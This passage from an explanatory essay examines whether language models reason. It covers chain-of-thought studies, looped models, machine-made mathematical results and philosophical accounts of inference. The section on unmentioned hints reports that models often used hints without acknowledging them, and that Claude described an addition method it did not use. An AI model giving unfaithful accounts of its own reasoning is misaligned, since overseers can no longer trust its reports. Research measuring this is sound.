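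In one of the study's problems, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20, but the right answer is 19 because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. A sentence that prompts the model to check its first idea can therefore matter more than any calculation. On average, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had more influence than those that did calculations, probably because the calculations often followed from the plan. The study covered only 20 chains of reasoning on ten problems, all of which the model solved only some of the time.

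Deleting a sentence is a less reliable test. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that removing one important step often changed little, because the model could recover the answer from other steps. But *Cliff Tokens* (2026) describes single tokens after which the chance of success drops sharply, and reports that removing the first of them could make a failing attempt succeed.

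### When the answer comes early

Some steps in a chain of reasoning may still have no effect on the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured how likely each answer was after every step. Models typically moved from temporary guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before the chain ended, and the remaining steps did not change that answer's probability. Stopping at that point shortened chains by up to 55 per cent with little effect on accuracy.

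How early this happens depends on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recall, with GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. They stopped DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS at various points and tried to predict the final answer by probing the activations, by making the model answer immediately, and by having another model read the text so far.

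On the recall questions, the probe and the immediate answers were accurate from the start, long before a conclusion appeared in the text. On the science questions, all three methods started near chance with DeepSeek-R1 and improved together, which suggests that the answer was forming as the model wrote. The difference between the two kinds of question was smaller for GPT-OSS. Stopping when the probe was confident saved up to 80 per cent of the tokens on the recall questions but only 30 per cent on the science questions. In smaller models, the answers to the recall questions were harder to predict at the start of the chain.

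### Traces from the wrong maze

In the position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Subbarao Kambhampati and his group at Arizona State University call it wishful to treat the intermediate tokens a model writes before its answer as thoughts (Kambhampati, Valmeekam et al., 2026). They accept that these tokens improve answers and that some may happen to make sense to a reader. But developers usually reward only the final answer, so training doesn't require the text before it to be a valid derivation. They suggest that the tokens work as a learned addition to the prompt, which makes the right answer more likely and need not mean anything to people.

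The main evidence in *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) comes from mazes, where a program can check every step. The researchers trained transformers with about 380 million parameters to find paths through 30 × 30 grids. In the training data, a trace before each path listed the squares that the search algorithm A* considered. Some networks learned from correct traces, and others from "swapped" traces, in which each maze came with its own correct path but the trace for a different maze.

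The networks trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they found valid paths 83.3 per cent of the time. Networks trained on correct traces did so 79.9 per cent of the time, and networks trained without traces 10 per cent. On cave-like mazes, the figures were 89.1 per cent with swapped traces and 56.2 per cent with correct ones. When the researchers gave the correct-trace network for these mazes further training that rewarded only valid paths, its accuracy rose to 89.1 per cent, but the share of its successful answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent.

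Valmeekam and colleagues also found that networks trained on a mixture of correct and swapped traces could do worse than those trained on either kind alone. They conclude that the traces' consistency matters more than their meaning. They doubt that a longer trace means more effort. A network trained on mazes solved 5 of 100 grids with nothing between start and goal, often writing until it reached its length limit.

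These experiments show that a trace can help even when it doesn't make sense, but they don't show that a network trained on correct traces doesn't use their content. Training on swapped traces makes the content useless, so the network has to learn to find the path another way. The irrelevant trace may then work like a row of dots, while the network does the search in its activations. Training the same network with dots in place of the traces would be a good test of this explanation.

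The group's own follow-up shows that irrelevant traces don't always help. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, repeated the swap with the artificial school mathematics problems that Ye, Xu and colleagues had used to argue that small models plan their solutions. The networks trained on problems of up to 15 operations:

| Traces in training | Mazes | Mathematics, up to 15 operations | Mathematics, 20 operations |
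|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79.9% | 100% | 83.3% |
| Swapped | 83.3% | 81.7% | 16.5% |
| None | 10.0% | 87.6% | 18.0% |

(Always answering 0 would score about 15 per cent on the mathematics problems.)

Here, reasoning traces swapped in from other problems gave slightly worse results than no traces, and the network solved longer problems only with traces about the problem itself. This fits the theory that written steps matter most when each step depends on the one before it.

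A useful trace can still be invalid. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6 per cent of the right answers from the network trained on correct traces came with an invalid trace. The researchers also tried scrambling the words in the first tenth of each training trace. No trace then passed the check, but the network did as well as it had with correct training traces. The scrambled part kept all its names and numbers and the rest was intact, which makes this result less surprising. With the first 30 per cent scrambled, accuracy at 20 operations fell to 43.5 per cent, still far above the score without a trace.

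Puduppully and colleagues also question the evidence for planning. The models of Ye and colleagues rarely calculated a quantity they didn't need, but the question always asked for the last quantity in a chain. When Puduppully and colleagues asked about an earlier quantity, the model sometimes kept calculating towards the last one. The share of correct solutions with unneeded steps rose from 0.4 to 3.7 per cent, and from 1.3 to 9.6 per cent when problems contained more surplus information. Some of the apparent planning was therefore a habit of working towards the end of the chain. But more than 90 per cent of correct solutions still had no unneeded steps, so the model had also learned to adapt to the question.

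Kambhampati and colleagues also argue that the "aha" DeepSeek-R1 sometimes writes does not reflect a sudden change of mind, as it might in a person. They say the model has no such internal state, and that its next forward pass differs only in having one more token to read. This seems hasty, because the key-value cache is a running state. Boppana and colleagues found that "aha" moments and changes of direction occurred almost only in chains where the probed answer also shifted strongly, though it was less clear whether the shifts happened at the same steps.

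### Hints that go unmentioned

Even if a chain of thought causes the answer, it may omit other causes. To test this, researchers ask a model the same question twice, once with a hint such as "an expert thinks the answer is B". If the hint changes the answer to B, they check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Anthropic ran such tests on reasoning models in 2025. According to Brauer and colleagues' summary, in many settings the models mentioned the hint less than 20 per cent of the time when they had used it, though in some settings they mentioned it much more often.

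Newer omission rates are lower, but they vary with the automatic judge used. In *Lie to Me* (2026), models failed to acknowledge the hint in 30.3 per cent of cases according to one judge and 17.4 per cent according to another. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, the two judges' figures differed by 43 percentage points. The questions and hints also differed from Anthropic's, so the lower rates don't show that models have become more open about using hints. Models often mentioned a hint in the chain of thought but not in the answer they gave the user, so the rate also depends on which text researchers examine.

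A hint can also make the reasoning steps redundant. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), hinting at an answer raised the model's agreement with that answer from 37 to 95 per cent. Most of the chains written with the hint still read like reasoning but contained no step with a lasting effect on the result, whereas those written without it usually contained at least one.

These tests can detect when a model leaves something out, but they can't show that a chain of thought with no omissions is accurate. A model may also describe a method it didn't use, as Claude did when it explained how it added two numbers.

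### Reasoning that is never written

If the words matter less than the computation, a model might not need to write them. A written token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the vector the model uses to choose it contains thousands of numbers.

Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", feeds this vector back in as the next input. Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced it in 2024. They first trained a model on written steps, then replaced more and more of the steps with vectors. The resulting model did better than one using written steps on logic problems that require searching through several possibilities. On school mathematics, it did worse than a model using written steps but better than one using no steps. Hao and colleagues suggest that one vector can represent several possible next steps, whereas writing a step means choosing one.

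Looped transformers add the hidden steps within a single forward pass. In 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained one with 3.5 billion parameters, called Huginn. If R is the repeated block of layers, e the encoded input and sₖ the activations after k repetitions, then

sₖ₊₁ = R(sₖ, e)

A small model can do more computation on a hard problem, without adding parameters, by repeating a block of its layers. Huginn's scores on reasoning tests improved as it repeated the block more often, up to a point. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) explains that some later models, such as Ouro, read the input only once and pass only the state from one repetition to the next.

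Better scores don't show that each repetition carries out a step we could name. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examined what the layers do as the loop runs. In many of the models, the activations after each layer settled to a fixed point, a value that further repetitions don't change. Different layers had different fixed points, so the model ended up repeating the same cycle of activations. Within each repetition, the layers also went through stages much like those of an ordinary model from its first layer to its last.

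This looks more like a model that goes over the whole problem repeatedly, improving its result until it settles, than a loop that performs step one on its first pass and step two on its second. It can still be an algorithm, since many numerical methods work by repeated correction, and a program that has finished also stops changing. Researchers would have to intervene on the intermediate results to tell these possibilities apart.

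Researchers have only begun to run tests of this kind. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a method for models that reason in vectors, in which researchers replace the vector at one step, let the model continue, and measure the effect on later steps and the answer. The same method can test whether a vector represents several possible answers at once. In looped models, what happens to the state during the repetitions is still largely unexplored, according to *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*.

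## New algorithms and proofs produced by networks

New algorithms and proofs are evidence against the simplest lookup-table account, because a model can't retrieve a result whole if no document in its training data contained it. But the model may have recombined known pieces, or a program around it may have tried a huge number of candidates until one worked.

A result that seems new may also have been published already. In October 2025 a manager at OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, quickly explained that "open" on the site meant only that he knew of no solution, and that GPT-5 had found published papers he had missed.

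### Networks inside a search loop

In some systems, a network only generates candidates, while a search procedure selects which ones to develop and an automatic checker scores them. Matrix multiplication is a common test for these systems. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices, or grids of numbers, usually takes eight multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method to the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

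AlphaTensor, which DeepMind published in 2022, turned the search for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications into a single-player game. The game starts with a three-dimensional table that records which products of matrix entries belong in each entry of the answer. Each move chooses one multiplication and subtracts its contribution from the table. The game ends when the table contains only zeros, and the number of moves is the number of multiplications in the scheme. A network trained on the game suggested moves and estimated how many more were needed, and a tree search used both to look ahead. For 4 × 4 matrices, AlphaTensor found a scheme with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0.

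Within months, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer beat some of AlphaTensor's other records without a neural network, using random walks between matrix multiplication schemes. If a good search could have found a new algorithm without a network, the algorithm is weak evidence about what the network does.

FunSearch (2023), also from DeepMind, used a pretrained language model to propose candidates. Researchers write a program but leave one function open, and the model writes versions of that function. The checker runs each program and scores the result, and the best versions go into the next prompt. One task was to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid with three positions along each dimension, with no three points on a line. FunSearch found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. Its output was a short program that people could read and run, so this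 is invention in the third, everyday sense.

AlphaEvolve (2025) extends the method to much longer programs. It keeps a population of programs, has language models propose changes, scores the results and builds the next generation from the best, as described in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026). The models' weights stay fixed. AlphaEvolve did worse at finding matrix multiplication schemes when its developers switched off the evolutionary loop or used only a small language model, so the search and the language model both contributed.

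### Forty-eight multiplications instead of 49

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a scheme that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers (numbers that may include the square root of −1) with 48 multiplications. The saving grows with the size of the matrix, because the scheme also works on blocks. Matrices of 1,024 × 1,024 need five rounds, since 4⁵ = 1,024, and the count falls from 49⁵, about 282 million, to 48⁵, about 255 million. For N × N matrices, *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives a growth rate of about N^2.792, compared with N^2.807 for Strassen's method. (Some known methods grow more slowly still, but they pay off only for impractically large matrices.)

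The claim needs a qualification, because mathematicians could already multiply 4 × 4 matrices of numbers with 48 multiplications. Shmuel Winograd's method of 1968 uses the identity

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

Each entry of the 4×4 product is a sum of four products, so it needs two multiplications of the form (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁), which makes 32 for the 16 entries. The products a₁a₂ depend only on the row and b₁b₂ only on the column, so the whole matrix needs only eight of each, for a total of 48. Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970. But both methods require b₂a₂ to equal a₂b₂, which is true of numbers but usually not of matrices, so neither works when the entries are themselves blocks of a larger matrix. AlphaEvolve's scheme was new because it doesn't have this restriction.

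Other researchers soon found a version of it that doesn't need complex numbers, described in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025). Anyone can verify such a scheme by expanding the 48 products on a computer and comparing the result with the definition of matrix multiplication.

However, a checker covers only the cases it tests. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a problem for which the researchers asked AlphaEvolve for a construction that works for every whole number n but scored it only on perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found optimal solutions for the perfect squares. Some of its programs generated the right construction directly, while others happened to work without using the underlying principle. The paper plots one program's performance for all n, and that program was optimal for only some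 of the other numbers. A search loop, like training, can therefore produce a heuristic that looks like a general algorithm.

### A learning rule discovered by machine

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a program that plays video games, by rewarding it for good results. A learning rule determines how the agent's weights change after each stretch of experience. People have usually designed these rules by hand, but in a 2025 paper in *Nature*, researchers at Google DeepMind described one that a machine had discovered.

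The rule is a neural network. It reads an agent's recent actions, predictions and rewards and produces targets, and the agent adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to those targets. The researchers trained many agents this way on 57 Atari games, then used gradient descent to change the rule so that agents trained with it would earn more reward. The finished rule outperformed established hand-designed rules on the Atari games and on ProcGen, a set of games not used to discover it.

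This is a new learning algorithm, but it exists only as weights. People can run it on new problems, but they can't read it as a formula or prove that it works, so the evidence for it is test scores. Gradient descent found the rule, but people chose the training games and decided that the rule should set targets.

### A geometry problem from 1946

General-purpose language models have since produced new mathematics without a search program built for the task. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points. If we place n points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A row of points gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2n. By rescaling the grid, Erdős found arrangements with about

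n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. The model's proof constructs, for infinitely many values of n, arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

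Erdős's grid corresponds to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems that have more symmetries, which produce more differences of length one. To show that suitable systems exist, it used tools that number theorists knew well but nobody had expected to matter for this problem.

Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. Others later translated it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked one of the deep results the proof relies on.

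This is strong evidence against retrieval, since no document contained the answer and experts in the field expected the opposite one. The proof's ingredients came from the literature, so it can be called a recombination, but that doesn't explain how the model found this combination among far too many to try at random. OpenAI says that it hadn't trained the model specifically for mathematics and that the model had no scaffold for searching through proof strategies. Most of the selection must therefore have taken place in the model's own computation and its chain of thought, which OpenAI published in abridged form.

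### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, largely the work of an unreleased model, with claimed results on 372 groups of related problems. The manuscripts include claims about some of the best-known questions in mathematics and computer science. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. We can't calculate a success rate from these figures, because a group may cover several problems and OpenAI left out less significant results.

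The manuscripts have been only partly verified. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks that some of the unformalised proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Some of the texts are also very hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), written by a mathematician, reports a colleague's comment that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected one of them outright.

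A Lean proof guarantees that a formal statement follows from the axioms. A mathematician still has to confirm that the statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

The formalised results alone probably include more new theorems than any earlier system produced. They are weaker evidence about how the model works than the geometry proof is, because OpenAI did not publish the prompts and experts have had time to study only a few of the arguments.

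### Sixty-eight open problems on a fixed budget

Companies choose which successes to announce. To get a fairer measure, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, fixed the problems in advance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and would each deserve a paper in a leading journal if a person solved them. Each model made one attempt per conjecture, with limits of 72 hours and $300 of computing. It had no internet access or human help, but it could use Lean, other mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers from 2022 or earlier. An attempt counted only if it produced a complete proof or disproof in Lean.

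GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, settled two of the 68. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, settled none.

Astra also disproved a conjecture that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem, but this cost $405, which was over the budget. The problem concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection of numbers has a different sum. Powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, which have a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best known sets had brought this fraction down to about 0.22, and Astra proved that it can be as small as we like.

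In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra brought its total to five conjectures, at a cost of more than $220,000. It disproved one of them six times, and after a first look Adamczewski and Bloom think the disproofs use three different arguments. A model that had stored a single proof would probably repeat it, so this is modest evidence that Astra worked the arguments out. A stored proof is unlikely in any case, because nobody had published one.

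The low score may understate the models' mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's October release. That total is a poor measure of reliability because it combines different models and budgets and omits most failures.

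### Who or what made the discovery

Credit for a machine-made result may belong to the network, to the search loop or checker around it, to the people who chose the problem, or to earlier literature. These contributions can be hard to separate even when everyone agrees that the result is right. For example, several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model came up with some of its October questions itself, because the questions are too specialised for anyone at the company to have thought of. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this.

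A dispute over an enzyme shows how much can remain unclear. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists gave Claude five examples of reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and told it to look for interesting new ones in public databases. Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, reports that about 950 copies of Claude examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours, picked out about 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20.

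In viruses that infect bacteria, one copy found a long series of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside the gene for one such enzyme. Biologists already knew of the enzyme, so only the repeats and a partner gene were claimed as new. The system's function is not yet known.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he had been studying the same system for four years. He had not published his findings but had shared drafts and data with Claude while using it for his work. He suspects that Anthropic trained later models on this material, though he says he can't be sure. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, reports Anthropic's reply that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts and knew of no earlier publication.

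Mestre's claim to have been first looks strong. New York Times reporters examined his messages and figures, and another scientist confirmed that many people in the field knew of his work. This doesn't settle whether his work influenced Claude. If it didn't, Claude rediscovered the result independently. That would be as impressive as a first discovery as evidence about the model, because a model can't retrieve a result that is absent from its training data, even if other people know it.

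Anthropic's best evidence is in its preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues cite session transcripts in which Claude finds the repeats by reading the DNA directly, and they report signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This evidence makes it unlikely that Claude simply recited a description of the system. But if Claude had learned from Mestre's drafts, it could have been more likely to treat the repeats as important when it read the DNA, so the evidence doesn't rule out his influence.

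His work could also have reached the model through a patent filed in 2023 by a company he had advised, which covers enzymes he had found. If the filing was in the training data, Anthropic's statement about user transcripts would not apply to it. It is unclear whether the filing mentions the repeats.

OpenAI faces a similar dispute. According to The Next Web, it announced in September that an internal model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with about 10,000 agents working for 88 hours. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, mathematicians working on related problems, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. A Lean proof can't resolve such a dispute because it doesn't show where the ideas came from.

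### Records that would settle such disputes

In a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom cite, the mathematician Terence Tao listed what most announcements leave out: the failed attempts, the cost, the amount of human guidance, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. A company could easily supply the first three by publishing every prompt and full transcript, the number of attempts, the computing used, and a list of problems chosen before the work began. Epoch AI has published most of this for its own test, including some complete transcripts.

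Establishing whether earlier work influenced Claude is harder, because it requires access to the training data. An independent auditor could search Anthropic's data for Mestre's drafts, the patent filing and "jumbotrons", his group's nickname for the enzymes. The auditor would also need records of which user conversations the company had kept and how it had used them. Finding the drafts would not prove that they had influenced Claude, but a thorough search that found nothing would make such influence very unlikely.

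Repeating the search with a model trained before Mestre shared his work would be less informative. If that model found the repeats, it could not have learned of them from him. But he has used Claude for about three years, so the model would have to be about that old, and it might fail simply because it is much weaker.

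## What a process must be like to count as reasoning

Whether language models reason depends partly on what counts as reasoning, and philosophers disagree about that even for people. *What is inference?* (Boghossian, 2012) gives a simple example. You wake up and recall that it rained last night. You know that if it rained, the streets are wet, so you conclude that they are wet. A language model given the same two premises will write the same conclusion. The proposed definitions of reasoning differ over what has to happen between the premises and the conclusion.

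### Two arguments that skip the definition

Training a language model to predict the next token doesn't rule out reasoning, because the goal of training is different from what the trained system does to reach that goal. Natural selection, similarly, favours animals that leave more descendants, but animals manage this by seeing, remembering and finding food. Developers also train models further for purposes other than prediction. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to argue that a language model can't reason because it only predicts the next token or only multiplies matrices.

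Kelly makes a similar point in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, using three levels of explanation from the neuroscientist David Marr: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the machinery that carries it out. "It predicts tokens" describes the problem and "it multiplies matrices" describes the machinery, but neither specifies the procedure. For example, the parity network of van Rossem and Saxe multiplied matrices both before and after it learned the general algorithm. Facts about a design can rule out some procedures, but only with a proof, as in the theorems about transformers of fixed depth.

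Inferring reasoning from fluent text is also a mistake. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes the "Eliza effect", our tendency to see understanding in any machine with a hint of humanlike language. Test scores can mislead us too. BERT, an early language model, did almost as well as people on a test of choosing the statement that fits an argument. One argument was that felons should be allowed to vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. BERT had to decide whether car theft "is" or "is not" a felony. Words such as "not" gave away many of the answers, and when researchers removed these clues, BERT did little better than guessing.

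### Steps that support the conclusion

Under the broadest definitions, a system reasons if it reaches conclusions from the information it has. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) includes in its definition both formal reasoning, which manipulates symbols by explicit rules, and informal reasoning, which relies on intuition and heuristics. A model that adds numbers using many small heuristics could be reasoning in the informal sense.

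A stricter version requires intermediate steps, each of which supports the next. Researchers can test this by changing a step and checking whether the answer changes to match. When they replaced "Texas" with "California" inside Claude, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If changing a supposed step has no effect on the answer, that is evidence that the step didn't support it. Written steps that appear after the answer has settled are also evidence against reasoning through those steps, although the model may have taken other steps in its activations.

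A process can count as reasoning even if its steps are bad. Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argue that language models don't think, because thinkers are mostly rational and the models, if they thought, would not be. In their view, a model's premises are only about words, and the probability of the word "bananas" is not evidence about bananas. In *How LLMs Might Think* (2026), Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager reply that an incorrect inference is still an inference. A teacher who marks a student's step as wrong still accepts that the student made an inference.

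This reply seems right, and it means that when a model subtracts the small kiwis from the total, we can't tell from its wrong answer whether it is reasoning badly or not reasoning at all. We also accept that a person who makes a mistake may still have been reasoning.

### The same procedure for any subject

The rain example has the form "if P, then Q; P; therefore Q", which logicians call modus ponens. It works whatever P and Q are about. The philosopher Nicholas Shea distinguishes general procedures of this kind from computations tied to particular contents. A model that has learned to write "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" has learned a link between particular words.

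Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum base a definition of inference on this idea. The thoughts involved must have a sentence-like structure, and the transition between them must happen only because a rule built into the system applies to that structure. As Gottlieb and colleagues point out, the rule can be a bad one, such as "if P, then Q; Q; therefore P". A system can also have a rule and often break it by mistake, so errors in a long puzzle don't show that the rule is missing.

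One way to test for a general procedure is to change the subject and keep the form. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, proposes a measure. Let κ(·|x) be the model's probabilities for the next token after a text x, and let t(x) be a version of the text with the same logic. The model passes if

V(κ(·|x), κ(·|t(x))) ≤ ε

where ε is a small number and V is half the sum of the differences between the probabilities, ignoring their signs. If "wet" and "dry" have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 after one wording, and 0.7 and 0.3 after another, V is 0.2.

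A good score still doesn't prove that the model uses the rule. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) gives the example of a network that tells cats from dogs, whose answers may fit both a rule about pointy ears and a rule about slitted pupils. She takes her sense of tacit knowledge from the philosopher Martin Davies. To credit the network with tacit knowledge of one rule in this sense, we need to find an internal structure that the rule describes and that causes the answers. One experiment she discusses changed the Eiffel Tower's location, as stored in a model, from Paris to Berlin. The model then also wrote that people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate. This is evidence that one stored fact supports several conclusions, but not that the model has a rule of logic.

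Millière and Buckner cite closer evidence. Y. Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to follow chains of assignments in simple programs, such as a = 5, b = a, c = b. Interventions showed that it had learned a general mechanism for following the chain, whatever the variables and values. Earlier in training it had relied on shallow heuristics. The evidence is less clear for language models trained on ordinary text. G. Kim and colleagues (2025) found a general circuit for syllogisms, but a model's knowledge of the world could override it when the two conflicted.

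The content of a problem also affects how well people reason. They are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion, and they find it easier to check a rule about under-age drinking than a rule of the same form about letters and numbers. Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found similar effects in language models. Few people would qualify as reasoning if content could never matter, so it is fairer to ask whether a general procedure exists and contributes to the answer.

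The philosopher Cameron Buckner proposes a less demanding standard, partly so that animals can meet it. Some lions have learned that giraffes, which can kill with a kick, are safe to attack when stuck in a sandy riverbed. Buckner says a lioness makes an inference when she recognizes a new situation as one of this kind, even though she relies on similarity rather than logic. On this account, a model that generalizes from similar cases can still be reasoning. It would fail to qualify only if it merely reproduced memorized input-output pairs.

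### Whether models only associate

Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that if language models think at all, they only associate. Suppose you got sick after eating lutefisk, and its smell now makes you nauseous. Learning that someone had poisoned the fish won't cure the nausea. It fades only if you meet the smell repeatedly without getting sick, or if the smell becomes linked to something pleasant. They propose that a mental transition is probably an association if only such experiences, and not reasons, can change it directly.

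They argue that training changes models in just these ways. A model that has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously" stops doing so after training on enough text in which other words follow "sleep". Low ratings from people discourage rude answers much as punishment would. They don't accept that giving a model information in a chat counts as changing its transitions by reasons.

Their test is weak evidence, because the way a process was learned doesn't determine how it works. Gradient descent alone also shaped the parity network, which ended up following a general rule. It also isn't obvious that chatting should be excluded, because models that add in base 10 by default could often switch to base 9 when told to, whereas the nausea doesn't respond to information.

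### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian sets a higher standard, the Taking Condition. The thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of this. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), he imagines a gloomy man who thinks "there is so much suffering in the world" whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun". The two thoughts are related in content, but the man doesn't treat his fun as evidence of suffering, so he isn't inferring anything.

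Boghossian wants to explain why we can blame people for reasoning badly but not for digesting badly. He excludes computers because we don't hold them responsible for their inferences. He also excludes the human visual system and non-human animals, which lack the necessary control. He includes young children, such as a boy playing hide and seek who sees Jill's bicycle against a tree and concludes that she is behind a different tree, since she wouldn't give herself away.

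If you have to apply your belief that the rain supports the conclusion, applying it looks like another inference, which needs another act of taking, and so on without end. Boghossian answers that in basic cases we just see that the conclusion follows and can act on this without a further inference, just as a tennis player can act on an intention to hit a backhand whenever the ball comes to the left. Most everyday inferences are too quick for any conscious act of taking, so he holds that the taking is tacit.

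Others would drop the condition, including Wright (2012) and Smithies, who argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that it can't explain all the knowledge we ordinarily think we gain by inference. *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) proposes testing theories of inference differently, by whether they explain why it is so odd to draw a conclusion while judging the inference to be bad.

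Researchers could test part of the condition by looking for a state in a language model that represents whether one statement supports another, and then suppressing it. If the model still accepted the premises but stopped drawing the conclusion, the state would be playing some of the role of taking the premises to support the conclusion. If nothing changed, that would be evidence against the state having this role. The model's own statement that a conclusion follows is poor evidence, since Claude's explanation of an addition described carrying a one when it had computed the sum another way.

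People's reports are unreliable too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who tended to choose the right-hand pair from a row of identical stockings. When asked why, none of them mentioned the pair's position.

If tacit taking is enough for people, it is hard to see why a similar hidden state wouldn't be enough for a model. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think a built-in rule can do much of what taking is meant to do. If so, the taking condition adds little to the demand for a general procedure. Boghossian's version also requires responsibility, which no experiment on activations can establish, because it depends on whether we should treat the model as an agent that could have done otherwise.

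### Understanding the symbols

John Searle's Chinese room argument, from 1980, challenges the idea that following a program could ever be enough for understanding. Searle imagines sitting in a room with an English version of a program for holding conversations in Chinese. People pass Chinese characters under the door, and he follows the instructions and passes back other characters. The replies make sense to the people outside, but he doesn't understand any Chinese. A computer running the program does only what he does, so he concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either. Unlike Block's argument, which applies only to a machine that searches a giant table, Searle's applies to any program.

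A common reply is that Searle is only part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorize the program, do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain a second understanding that he has no access to, though neither side has a way to test this.

Searle's Chinese room argument matters only if reasoners must understand their symbols. In the room, Searle could apply modus ponens to Chinese sentences by the shapes of their characters, so he could use a general logical procedure without knowing what the sentences mean. If he is right that following rules isn't enough for understanding, no experiment on activations could show that a model meets this stricter definition, because he could also carry out by hand any procedure the researchers found.

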